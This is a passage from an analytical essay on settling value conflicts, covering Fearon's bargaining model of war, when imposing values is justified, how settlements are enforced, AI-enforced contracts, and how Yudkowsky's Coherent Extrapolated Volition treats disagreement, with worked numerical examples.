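If nothing happens without unanimous agreement, nobody can use the prospect of becoming dictator to extract concessions. But each person can hold up all the others, who would accept almost any improvement over nothing. Starting from the status quo has a similar problem, and also favors people who already have more than their share. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to set a party's baseline at what would happen if an agent with aims opposite to that party's made the other side's decisions. This would bring the worst harms into every negotiation.

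Cederborg proposes that the process ignore any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve approves of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would have no effect on the bargain, even with the random draw. He presents this as a large family of possible rules, and much depends on the details. The prude might say he wants to keep the lewd man away from the book for the man's own good. If Steve wants to attack his neighbours, their wish to restrain him is also a preference about Steve, and he is unlikely to approve of counting it. The rule would have to distinguish between protecting oneself and controlling someone else, which is the old problem of deciding what lies within each person's boundary.

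Equal shares of the world might seem a safer starting point. Each 1% of the people would get 1% of the resources and no power over anyone else's share. But suppose the hostile group can use its share to create suffering minds, and that each unit of resources does 100 times as much harm as the majority can do good with it. If the majority care about those minds, their position is worth

0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01

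This is exactly what the random draw was worth to them. Equal shares remove the group's power to hurt its neighbours directly, but it can still demand everything from people who care about what happens in its territory. To prevent this, the starting point has to include a ban on creating minds in order to make them suffer, and the ban would have to bind the hostile group without its agreement.

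## When will a party impose its values instead, and what makes a settlement last?

A ban that binds a group without its agreement is a small imposition inside a larger bargain. A party can fully impose its values by force, by majority vote or by lot. These methods can favour different sides. If 60% of people are welfarists but the ecologists would win a fight 80% of the time, a vote favours the welfarists and force favours the ecologists.

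| Method | Welfarists' expected score | Ecologists' expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 20 | 80 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 |
| Draw weighted by numbers | 60 | 40 |

Force has the weakest claim to fairness, because being strong doesn't make a side's values better or more widely shared. People may still come to accept the values a victor imposes. Forethought's examples include religious conversion by conquest and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. As the first example shows, people can come to accept such values whether or not they are good.

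A vote gives everyone an equal say, and it has a good claim to be fair if majorities shift from issue to issue, so that people who lose today can expect to win on something else. But if the same 60% win every time, the ecologists have no influence despite their equal votes. Forethought adds that people may vote to show loyalty to a group, in which case the result is weak evidence of which policy they think best.

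Drawing lots gives the minority a real chance and doesn't treat anyone's values as superior. But everything depends on one result, and here the minority has a 40% chance of ruling the majority. Many small draws are much less risky. If the two sides drew lots separately for each of 1,000 similar forests, each side would win roughly its share, and the result would be close to a division of the land.

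In this example, the ecologists would rather fight than accept either the vote or the draw. Peaceful methods of imposition work only if the loser has a reason to accept the result, and whether it does depends partly on what it could get by fighting.

### Fearon's bargaining model of war

Wars destroy things that both sides value, so two sides that could foresee the result of a war would do better to agree to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

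Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 100 points. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10 points. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 points to A and 40 − 10 = 30 points to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 points is better for both than fighting. In general, if A's chance of winning is p (as a percentage), the acceptable shares for A run from

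p − A's cost to p + B's cost

In Fearon's model, some division of the prize would leave both sides better off than war, even if each expects to gain more from fighting than it loses. This contradicts the common view that war is rational whenever both sides expect a net gain. The range of such divisions is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Fearon assumes that the prize can be divided at any point and that neither side likes gambling on total victory, which excludes agents who value each additional share of the prize more than the last.

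Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what is at stake. If both sides thought the issue so important that the same deaths and ruined cities counted as a loss of only one point each, the range of acceptable deals would shrink to 59–61. This may help explain why conflicts of values are so hard to settle. The more the parties care about the issue, the less they mind the losses from fighting, and the fewer deals both will accept.

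Fearon's model leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from war while other people suffer the harm. He thinks both matter in practice, but he wanted to explain why sensible parties would fight.

### Secrets and bluffing

Suppose A doesn't know how much a war would cost B. There is a 40% chance that B's cost is 10, so that B will accept no less than 30 points, and a 60% chance that it is 30, so that B will settle for 10. If A offers 30 points, B certainly accepts and A keeps 70. If A offers only 10, it has a 60% chance of keeping 90 and a 40% chance of a war worth 50, for an average of

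0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74

A therefore makes the lower offer and takes a 40% risk of war, although there is always a deal that both would prefer.

B can't solve this by telling A what its cost is, because it would claim a cost of 10 in either case. Fearon proves, for a simple model of this kind, that such announcements change neither the offer nor the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as raising the risk of war. A party may also keep evidence of its strength secret, because a plan of attack is less useful once the enemy knows about it.

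Overconfidence can also rule out a deal. If a war costs each side 10 points, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120%. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so a disagreement must come from secrets or from imperfect reasoning. He suspects imperfect reasoning may matter more. If secrets about military strength were important, leaders should become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

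Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that secrets are also a poor explanation for long wars, because the two sides learn about each other as they fight. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Secrets don't explain the lead-up to the Second World War well either. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but it became more willing to fight as it learned more about them. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him".

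### Promises that nobody can rely on

Fearon's second explanation is that the parties can see a good deal but can't trust each other to keep it. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can believe the other's promise of peace.

An advantage to attacking first can have the same effect. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it attacked first but only 45% of the time if B did. A won't keep the peace for less than 65 points, and B won't keep it for less than 45. Together they need 110 points, but there are only 100 to divide.

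A shift in power can break a deal even if surprise attacks are impossible. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points a year for ten years, and the winner of a war gets all the remaining points. A has a 60% chance of winning this year, but B is growing stronger, and from next year A's chance will be 30%. A war now is still worth 50 points to A and 30 to B.

If they split every payment six to four, A would get 60 points in total and B would get 40, so both prefer this to war. But after the first year, 90 points are left. B could fight for them and expect 0.7 × 90 − 10 = 53 points, while the deal would give it only 36. B will therefore demand at least 53, which leaves A with at most 37. Even if B gives A the whole of the first payment, the most that A can count on is

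10 + (90 − 53) = 47

A expects 50 points from attacking now, so it attacks, even if it is quite sure that B would never start a war. As Fearon explains, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

If A's chance were going to fall only to 40%, B could credibly promise A up to 56 points, and they could avoid the war. Powell shows that large, fast shifts in power break deals in a much wider range of cases. The rising side can sometimes save the deal by giving up part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, for example, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains.

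Germany's fear of Russia before the First World War is a partial example. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but once it was stronger nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon doesn't think this caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growing strength made them more willing to risk war.

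### Goods that can't be divided

The third explanation is that the parties can't divide what they are fighting over. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. If one side must get everything and the other nothing, A and B can't settle on a division between 50 and 70.

Fearon finds this less convincing than the other explanations. The winner can usually compensate the loser with money or a concession on something else, and the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. When they don't, the obstacle is often political. Alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that neither country could have accepted the arrangement at home. Sacred values can create the same obstacle, because people who would never sell a holy place may also refuse to let a lottery decide who gets it.

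Powell treats indivisible goods as another commitment problem. If A and B drew lots for the prize at odds of 60 to 40, they would expect 60 and 40 points, each 10 more than from a war. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, and fighting is still worth 30 points to it. The draw prevents a war only if something makes B accept the result.

### When one side is almost certain to win

The ecologists and the welfarists can still gain from a deal even when one side is much stronger. The next table uses the Nash solution on Tomasik's frontier and leaves out losses from fighting.

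| Ecologists' chance of winning | Welfarists' expected score from fighting | Welfarists' score in the deal | Ecologists' score in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| 80% | 20 | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 21.9 | 95.2 |
| 99% | 1 | 6.1 | 99.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 99.97 |

At 99%, the ecologists get almost everything, and the result is close to imposition. The welfarists still get about six times what they would expect from fighting, because the ecologists lose so little by giving them their first few points.

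This deal is fragile because it gains the ecologists only 0.6 points. Even their best possible deal would gain them slightly less than one point. If negotiating and policing a deal reduces their gain by a full point, they are better off refusing and taking the 1% risk of losing.

If the ecologists are certain to win and would lose nothing by doing so, they can take all 100 points without a deal, so they have no strategic reason to give the welfarists anything. They might still concede something out of fairness, to keep an earlier promise, or because other potential opponents are watching. Tomasik acknowledges that a compromise is much harder to maintain once one faction controls everything and has no opposition. According to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, deals made before anyone knows the winner tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later ones tend to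 reflect bargaining power.

A weak side that expects to grow may have reason to delay settling. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild animal suffering is small now but could become much larger, so he wouldn't settle early for too little. He compares the movement to a startup deciding whether to sell. Waiting can be a mistake, as it was for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google and was worth less than that by 2012.

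Fearon's argument suggests a further danger in waiting. Suppose the ecologists have a 99% chance of winning today, but everyone expects the welfarists' chance to rise from 1% to 30%. If the ecologists wait, the welfarists will accept no less than 30 points, which leaves the ecologists with at most 91, whereas fighting today is worth 99 to them. Even if the welfarists sincerely promise never to ask for more than six points, the ecologists have a reason to impose their values now unless the welfarists can bind their successors to that promise.

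### Can imposition be right?

A party that can impose its values may also think it should. The simplest argument for doing so is that the other side's values are wrong. If slavery is wrong, a settlement that allows it in a tenth of the country permits a serious wrong, however fairly the parties reached it.

Another argument is that the people making the bargain can't consent on behalf of its victims. Forethought points out that much past moral progress came from groups that protested, went on strike and organised to end their own mistreatment. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. People may also design digital minds that never complain about how their owners treat them. Such victims depend on others to act for them, and the people who benefit from the mistreatment may never agree to stop.

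The argument from victims seems the stronger of the two, because ordinary morality already accepts it. We protect children from violent parents without waiting for the parents to agree. But the argument justifies much less than total imposition. If wild animals are victims, the welfarists may be entitled to stop their suffering, though that wouldn't entitle them to decide the ecologists' religion or how the ecologists bring up their children.

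The most common objection to imposing values is that the people who do it may be mistaken. Conquerors who converted people by force were often sure they were right. Forethought warns that we should expect modern values to look like progress to us, since they shaped the standards we judge by. Imposition can also silence the people who might have pointed out a mistake. Tomasik thinks open debate benefits most sides, because people generally want better-informed views and a diverse population may learn faster than a uniform one.

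But people can also be mistaken when they decide not to interfere. Those who tolerated slavery for the sake of peace made a terrible mistake. The risk of being mistaken is a better argument against irreversible impositions than against imposition in general. For example, the welfarists should hesitate longer before eliminating a species than before giving some of its members painkillers. This argument is also weaker for people who think there are no moral truths to be mistaken about, although they could still come to regret imposing their values.

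The second reply is reciprocity. If the welfarists may impose their values whenever they feel certain and have the power, so may everyone else, and the welfarists might lose the next contest. Tomasik has serious reservations about humans settling space, but he is willing to let others pursue it and hopes that in return they will guard against creating more suffering there. Reciprocity gives no strategic reason for restraint to a side that can never lose power. It might still persuade someone who wants to follow rules they could accept if an opponent followed them.

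Fighting does harm, so even a party that is sure to win has a reason to compromise. If the ecologists would lose five points by fighting, victory is worth 95 to them, and on Tomasik's frontier they would do better with any compromise that gives the other side up to about 22 points. Fighting does this harm even when the cause is justified, and much of it falls on people who had no part in the dispute, sometimes including the victims. This reason to compromise would be much weaker if advanced technology made victory quick and bloodless.

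### Checking and punishing breaches

A settlement lasts if each party expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Repeated dealings can achieve this without a court. Suppose a party could gain 10 points by breaking a deal, but would then lose the 3 points a year that cooperation brings. If the chance that the relationship will continue from one year to the next is w, keeping the deal is better when

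3w / (1 − w) > 10

This requires w to be above about 77%. Tomasik cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which the successful strategies cooperated first, punished defection, returned to cooperation when the other side did, and didn't try to do better than their partners.

This works only if the injured party survives to respond. Fearon's gunslingers can't rely on it, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the first betrayal may kill the one betrayed. Parties can sometimes reduce the danger by breaking a large exchange into small steps, none of which gives either side a decisive advantage, but this isn't always possible. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both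 clearly wanted to avoid.

Each side also has to find out about breaches in time. Tomasik thinks agreements on Earth are easy enough to verify, but he doubts that factions spread across galaxies could check on each other, partly because radio signals might not travel that far. He cites an estimate that a 22-terawatt signal could be detected 720 light-years away, and that the range grows as the square root of the power. A signal would then need about 130 billion terawatts to be detected 55 million light-years away. This is only about 0.03% of the sun's output, and relay stations could reduce the power needed, so a very advanced civilisation could probably send the message.

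His doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. Without faster-than-light travel, no outside force could respond in time even if news of a breach got through, so any enforcement would have to come from within each galaxy.

Mixing the factions in every region lets them watch each other, but it can also make people less safe, as Kaufmann argued about collapsing states. Mixing probably helps when each group can survive a surprise attack and call on allies, and does harm when whoever strikes first can destroy the others.

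Arming both sides can also make a settlement too expensive to keep. Powell notes that parties may choose war if the cost of deterring each other year after year exceeds the expected cost of removing the threat. If A had to spend two points a year on defence for ten years, peace would cost it 20 points, compared with 10 for a war with B. A shared enforcer that both sides trusted would be much cheaper.

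### Could advanced AI make contracts binding?

Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that people would no longer need to trust each other. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how the parties might write a constitution, build an artificial general intelligence that understands it and aims to enforce it, and give that system enough power to do so.

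If this worked, it would solve the problem of shifting power. In the ten-year example, B could promise A six points a year, and the enforcer would hold B to it after B became stronger. The two sides would avoid a war that would leave them 20 points worse off in total.

The suggestion is coherent but would be hard to carry out. Both parties would have to be able to check that the system had the agreed goal and that the other side hadn't secretly influenced it. The system would need more power than either party, which would make it as dangerous as any other enforcer that could conquer the people it protects. It would also have to settle cases that the constitution didn't cover, and the parties might disagree about those as deeply as they did about the original question. Forethought isn't very confident that such institutions will come about, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing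 for.

AI might also make agreements harder to reach. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems. He argues that their capabilities are hard to measure and could increase suddenly, which would create both secrets and rapid shifts in power. His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they improve. The same problem could arise between two human groups with their own AI systems. The groups would then need to survive a dangerous period of shifting power before they had an enforcer to protect them.

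### When the parties change

Even if nobody breaks a deal, it can stop suiting the parties because they grow at different rates. Forethought notes that people who care more about the distant future may save more and have more children, and so come to control a larger share of resources. If two groups start out equal and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1%, the first will be twice as large as the second after about 70 years. The larger group will then want better terms, and the smaller one may expect this in advance.

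Values also change. The ecologists' descendants might stop caring about termites while the contract still required everyone to protect them. If both sides wanted to drop the rule, they could agree to. If only one side had changed, the other could demand large concessions in return for releasing it.

The parties therefore have to decide how firmly to bind themselves. If the deal is easy to revise, whoever becomes stronger can take more, but if it can never be revised, their descendants have to live with its mistakes. Forethought's proposals for early deals about the future are meant to limit the second danger. The parties would have to show that they understood what they were signing, they could stake only a limited fraction of future resources, and deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made could be cancelled. Somebody would still have to judge which deals those were, and a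 party that regretted its deal would have an incentive to claim that it was one of them.

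## How should a process that combines everyone's values treat disagreement?

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act only where those wishes agree. A contract, by contrast, holds people to what they wanted when they signed it, even if they later learn that they were mistaken. Yudkowsky meant his process as a starting point, and one of its first tasks would be to work out whether people would rather replace it.

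In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his volition, and predicting it means extrapolating from what Fred thinks now. The prediction can go much further than correcting a mistaken belief. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody and would be horrified by the killing, Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

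One attraction of the proposal is that people could accept the method before they know the result. Arbital's entry on it compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one halfway between, but both might accept an AI that weighs the evidence. This works because both scientists are asking the same question. The entry acknowledges that people may not all be asking the same moral question, so the process needs rules for wishes that still conflict after extrapolation.

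### Coherence, spread and muddle

Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. If the best prediction is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your wish has some spread. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other. You are muddled about the banana if you would refuse it when offered but complain if nobody offered it.

Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle in those wishes and no strong opposition. It increases as more people agree, feel more strongly and become more settled in their views. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition reduces it less.

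Coherence is therefore different from a majority vote. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but suppose that out of 100 people, 60 want something with strength 1 and 10 oppose it with strength 7. Multiplying the number of people by the strength of their wish gives the opponents 70 points and the supporters 60. If we also halve the supporters' points because their wish is muddled, each opponent needs a strength of 3 to match them. Calculations like this require a common scale for different people's wishes, as weighted sums of utilities do.

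### Why preventing something takes less agreement

Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Wrongly preventing something should usually do less damage than wrongly bringing something about, because ruling out a narrow set of futures leaves people free to choose among all the others, while steering the world into a narrow set closes off nearly everything else.

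The rule also allows for mistakes in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. The further a prediction goes beyond what people could understand today, the less it should count as a reason to do something, but its weight as a reason to prevent something should fall more slowly.

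This asymmetry is sensible when everyone agrees which choice is the cautious one, but the ecologists and the welfarists wouldn't. The ecologists could ask the AI to prevent the wolves from being lost, and the welfarists could ask it to prevent the deer from suffering. Comparing how many futures each request rules out would settle the matter only if we knew how to count futures, and different ways of counting can favour different sides.

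Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules within two days of writing them. He worried that if every change to the process required a compromise, people could get stuck with the programmers' first attempt, because even ending that requirement would take a compromise. He decided that a sufficiently strong agreement might need the power to rewrite the process completely. This would make mistakes easier to correct but give a minority less protection against a large majority.

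### Leaving things alone, finding a shared option or drawing lots

The simplest approach is for the AI not to act on matters where people disagree. Almost everyone would want it to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but they wouldn't agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings. According to Arbital's entry, if the AI calculated that people didn't agree even about the paperclips, that would be a sign that somebody had defined extrapolation badly.

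Yudkowsky also accepts that humanity might want nothing coherent. In that case he doesn't want the programmers to force an answer out of the process. They could try a few other reasonable definitions, but if those failed too, the AI should shut down safely.

Sometimes people have to share one outcome. In Arbital's example, two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You should look for a kind that both like and that won't poison them. If there isn't one, you should find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and decide who wins by a coin toss or something similar.

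Scoring the drinks shows when each answer makes sense. Suppose one person scores orange juice at 100 and grape juice at 0, and the other has the opposite preferences. A coin toss between the two is worth 50 to each. If both score apple juice at 60, they would prefer it to the coin toss, but if both score it at 30, they would rather toss the coin. Someone who loses a coin toss over juice might win the next one, but a coin toss over the future of all wild animals would impose one person's values permanently.

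### Is doing nothing neutral?

Leaving pizza toppings alone is close to neutral because each person can choose their own without affecting anyone else, which is separation on a very small scale. But if the AI finds no agreement about wild animals and leaves them alone, the predators and parasites stay, and the ecologists get exactly what they want. On Tomasik's scale, the welfarists get 0 and the ecologists get 100, although a compromise could give each about 62.

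The same problem arises with resources that nobody owns yet. Suppose people disagree about how to use an empty galaxy. If the AI keeps everyone out until they agree, it favours those who wanted the galaxy left untouched. If it lets anyone in, it favours whoever arrives first. Dividing the galaxy equally also favours some values over others, since a person who wants a whole galaxy unspoiled gets little from a share of one.

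Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where it couldn't predict what people would decide. That uncertainty is a good reason to postpone an irreversible choice, but wild animals would go on suffering while people made up their minds, so the welfarists would lose the most from the delay.

He admits that handing a decision to humanity is itself a decision. Handing it to nobody is also a decision. Where people can't act separately, the process should probably compare doing nothing with the other options, instead of making it the default whenever they disagree.

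### Why not start from separate wishes?

If people disagree so much, the AI could extrapolate each person's wishes separately and carry them out in that person's own share of the world. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good outcome but a bad starting point. A process that extrapolates everyone's wishes together could still divide the world if it found that people want to live separately. But if the AI serves only separate wishes, nobody can redesign the rules that define each person's share and govern how the shares interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right at the first attempt.

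They would also have to decide who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky's example is a six-month-old baby. If the AI extrapolated only the baby's wishes, it might not find a wish to grow up into an ordinary human. It could then turn the baby into a very intelligent infant, to the parents' despair. A collective process could consider what everyone else thinks should happen to babies, and it could later decide whether to include chimpanzees.

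Readers took up this argument in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's essay *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, which questions a different part of the proposal. One suggested that the AI should work out each community's wishes separately, as in Scott Alexander's archipelago. Another objected that this would lock in the archipelago even if people later discovered something terrible about it. The first reader replied that the same worry applies to any design, because we never know everything relevant when we choose one.

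That answer seems right, and it weakens Yudkowsky's argument. A collective process can also make an irreversible choice. Yudkowsky himself thinks 80% of people might vote to exclude the other 20% from all later decisions. The minority could never vote its way back in, so starting collectively would have been an irreversible mistake for them.

People with separate shares can also join together, but they can't bind anyone who refuses. Whether that matters depends on the problem. A group that wants to build a shared city can manage without the people who don't want to live there, but a ban on creating suffering minds is of little use if those who want to create them can opt out.

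The baby is a harder case for defenders of separation, because somebody has to decide who gets a share before there are any shares. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to have some collective rules, but it doesn't show that everything must be open to collective decision from the start. The programmers could begin with protected shares that people can alter only if, say, 95% agree. This would protect any group larger than 5%, but it would also let that group block a change everyone else wanted. The programmers would have to choose the threshold, but a collective process would also require them to choose how much coherence it needs before it acts.

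### A parliament of delegates

Bostrom's parliamentary model has one way for a strong wish to defeat a more common but weaker one, even without the random-dictator fallback. Each delegate has limited influence and can use most of it on the issues that matter most to the person they represent.

Suppose 1,000 delegates, each with 100 points of influence, are deciding whether to allow a cheap but cruel way of keeping animals. If 900 of them slightly favour it and spend 5 points each, while 100 strongly oppose it and spend 60 points each, the opponents win by 6,000 points to 4,500. The opponents then have only 40 points each left for other decisions, while the others have 95.

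| Case | Majority of 900 | Minority of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority nearly indifferent | 5 points each, 4,500 in total | 60 points each, 6,000 in total | The minority prevents the cruelty |
| Majority benefits a lot from the cruelty | 20 points each, 18,000 in total | 100 points each, 10,000 in total | The minority loses |

Arbital's entry defends requiring vegans to give up influence in exchange for the protection of animals. Some people would prefer the programmers to build in that protection from the start, but the entry argues that the programmers have no special reason to listen to them instead of to people who disagree.

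This seems fair if we think of the animals as a cause some people care about. If the animals are victims with claims of their own, the arrangement looks much worse, because their defenders have to give up influence over their own lives to stop other people from doing wrong. The defenders also lose altogether if the majority gains enough from the cruelty, as the second row of the table shows.

### A majority content to harm others

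Yudkowsky discusses this danger by supposing that only 20% of people turn out to be kind after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might vote for a rule letting anybody with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since only the kind 20% would object. Arbital's entry describes a similar case, in which 90% of people want to be free to own artificial people as slaves.

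More careful voting rules don't necessarily protect a minority. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers AIs that follow the Condorcet criterion, a rule from voting theory which says that an option must win if it would beat every other option in one-on-one votes. If 51% of people agree about everything, their favourite option beats every alternative and so must win, even if each of them gains one point from it and each of the others loses a thousand.

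In 2004 Yudkowsky refused to start with the obvious remedy, a bill of rights that no majority could override. He thought that programmers who wrote their own list of rights into the process would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He hoped people would choose to add a bill of rights themselves. As a safeguard, he suggested that one broad-minded person, the Last Judge, might review the predicted outcome before the AI acted and either let the process continue or switch it off.

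A more elaborate proposal in Arbital's entry uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors as a check, weighting each contributor by how much they contributed.

1. The AI works out what everyone on Earth would want. The contributors can approve or reject the result but can't amend it. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
2. If they reject it, the AI repeats the calculation without those parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everybody else's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote again, and if they approve the new result, the AI carries it out.
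3. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely, and people decide what to do next.

The contributors have to judge only whether a result is too terrible to allow, so the designers would remove from the extrapolation any thought of rejecting a result to get a better one. They would also remove other people's worries about the check, so that the contributors couldn't influence the first result just by having a veto.

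### Is the contributors' check a form of imposition?

Rejecting the first result doesn't by itself impose anyone's values, because the contributors are only refusing to let others use a machine they built. Nobody is obliged, for example, to help 90% of humanity enslave all other minds.

A yes-or-no vote also limits how much the contributors can shape the future. Yudkowsky made a similar point about how many versions of the process the programmers should be allowed to try. Choosing among three versions gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence, which he thought acceptable. Choosing among 16 gives them 4 bits, enough to start picking the future they like best. But even one bit can matter a great deal if it decides between two very different worlds.

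The second step goes further, because it changes whose wishes count. If 90% of people had selfish wishes that the AI discarded, the remaining 10% would largely decide what happened to everyone. The other 90% wouldn't have agreed to this, so by the definition used for the other settlements, it is imposition, or something very close to it.

Arbital's entry defends the step as poetic justice. If it is acceptable to use power without caring about others, the selfish have no grounds to complain when somebody does it to them. This is a decent reply to someone who would disregard everybody else, but it fits the slaveowners in the example less well, because they might care a great deal about other humans and nothing about artificial people. If "others" means only humans, the filter lets the slaveowners' wishes through, and the artificial people are still slaves. If it includes artificial people,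 the designers have already decided the moral question that the majority got wrong. Including animals too might exclude the wishes of most people who eat meat.

The check also depends on the contributors being morally at least as good as everyone else. If 90% of them would like to own slaves too, they will approve the first result. An earlier generation of contributors might also have rejected an improvement. Yudkowsky notes that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Using the contributors' extrapolated wishes instead of their present opinions should reduce this danger, but only if extrapolation works well, which the check is partly meant to test.

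We would be justified in preventing the slavery for the same reason that we protect children from violent parents without the parents' consent. A rule against creating minds and mistreating them seems a better way to do this than discarding most people's wishes about everything, because it would leave the majority's other wishes intact and people could see exactly what it prohibited. It would be the kind of built-in right that Yudkowsky was afraid of getting wrong, but I think a narrow rule with some mistakes would be safer than a general test of who is selfish, since the test could contain the same mistakes and affect far more decisions.

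### Whose wishes count, and how much?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Arbital's entry, disputes that equal weight for every living person is the natural choice. He lists alternatives that somebody might sincerely defend. The process could include every creature whose wishes the AI can extrapolate, or everyone who has ever lived. It could also give weight to future generations, or weight people by the influence they already have. He doesn't think any of these is so obvious that people would stop arguing for the others.

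He also doubts that equal weights would prevent conflict, even though preventing it is one of the main reasons for proposing them. To give nobody a reason to fight, the process would have to offer each person at least as much influence as they could get by refusing to cooperate. With eight billion people, a group of 1,000 researchers, investors and regulators would together get one eight-millionth of the total weight, even though they might have the power to stop the project or build a rival.

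Equal weights would likewise give the ecologists a reason to fight if they were strong but outnumbered two to one.

One reply is that advanced technology could make everybody so rich that nobody would need to fight over shares. Christiano accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about the rest of the world, and satisfying one person's preferences about it may use resources that another wants for something else. More wealth also doesn't resolve disagreements about what should exist, such as whether there should be wolves.

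Arbital's entry defends counting all living people on the grounds that this choice is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough that people are likely to settle on it without negotiating. Living people include everyone now involved in politics. The dead and wild animals can't withdraw their support if the process leaves them out, and the extrapolated wishes of wild animals might also be very strange. The entry still includes babies and remote tribes who know nothing about AI, partly because it seems unkind to ignore powerless people who will live in the resulting world.

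These are reasonable answers, but they rest on different principles. The case for leaving out the dead and animals is partly that they can't cause trouble, but babies are included because people who can't cause trouble still matter. Equal weights are easier to defend as a fair way to treat living people than as terms the powerful would accept. If the aim is to avoid a fight, the designers may have to offer powerful people more than an equal share, as an ordinary bargain would.

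### Could more extrapolation reduce agreement?

Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would bring people's wishes closer together, because some disagreements rest on factual mistakes and others on feelings that people wish they didn't have. He also expected hatreds to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well. This argument offers hope for conflicts that come from hatred, but the ecologists and the welfarists can wish everybody well and still disagree about wolves.

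Armstrong thinks that extrapolation could instead make agreement harder, by moving people towards their ideals and away from the everyday situations in which they behave alike. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a total utilitarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. They differ more in how they vote, and still more in the world they would create with complete power over the universe, which might be paradise to one and hell to the others.

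Forethought likewise suspects that people's views may be similar now only because people have reflected so little. Advanced technology could make their views diverge, because people might redesign their own minds or take advice from AIs with different outlooks.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay replied that the AI should predict how people would respond to concrete situations they had to live through, instead of asking them to apply a slogan to the universe. A Marxist who had lived in several possible utopias might care less about the Marxist one. This could remove some of the disagreement, but deciding what to do with a distant galaxy would still be a very large and unfamiliar choice, and the free parameters in people's ethical views could still lead them to different answers.

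Armstrong would prefer to find the wishes people share now and only then extrapolate them. This would probably produce more agreement, but it would also keep present mistakes. If an AI had first collected the wishes Americans shared in 1800, it would have left out the abolitionists' wish to end slavery, because too many people opposed it. Extrapolating the shared wishes might not have brought it back.

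### When should the process run?

Even if everyone agrees on a procedure, its result can depend on when they use it. Forethought notes that under Nash bargaining, people who would have settled for a small share while they were poor may get much more if they bargain once they are rich.

Suppose two groups are dividing 100 galaxies. The modest group gets 90 points from its first galaxy and another 10 points from the other 99 together. The ambitious group gets one point from each galaxy. If neither group has anything yet, and neither will get anything without a deal, Nash's rule chooses the share s for the modest group that maximises the product of their scores. For shares of at least one galaxy, that product is

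(90 + 10(s − 1)/99) × (100 − s)

The product is largest when s = 1. The modest group then takes one galaxy and scores 90, and the ambitious group takes the other 99 and scores 99.

Now suppose the modest group already owns its one galaxy when the bargaining starts. It would keep those 90 points without a deal, so the rule counts only what it could gain from the other 99 galaxies. If it gets t of them, the product of the gains is

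(10t/99) × (99 − t)

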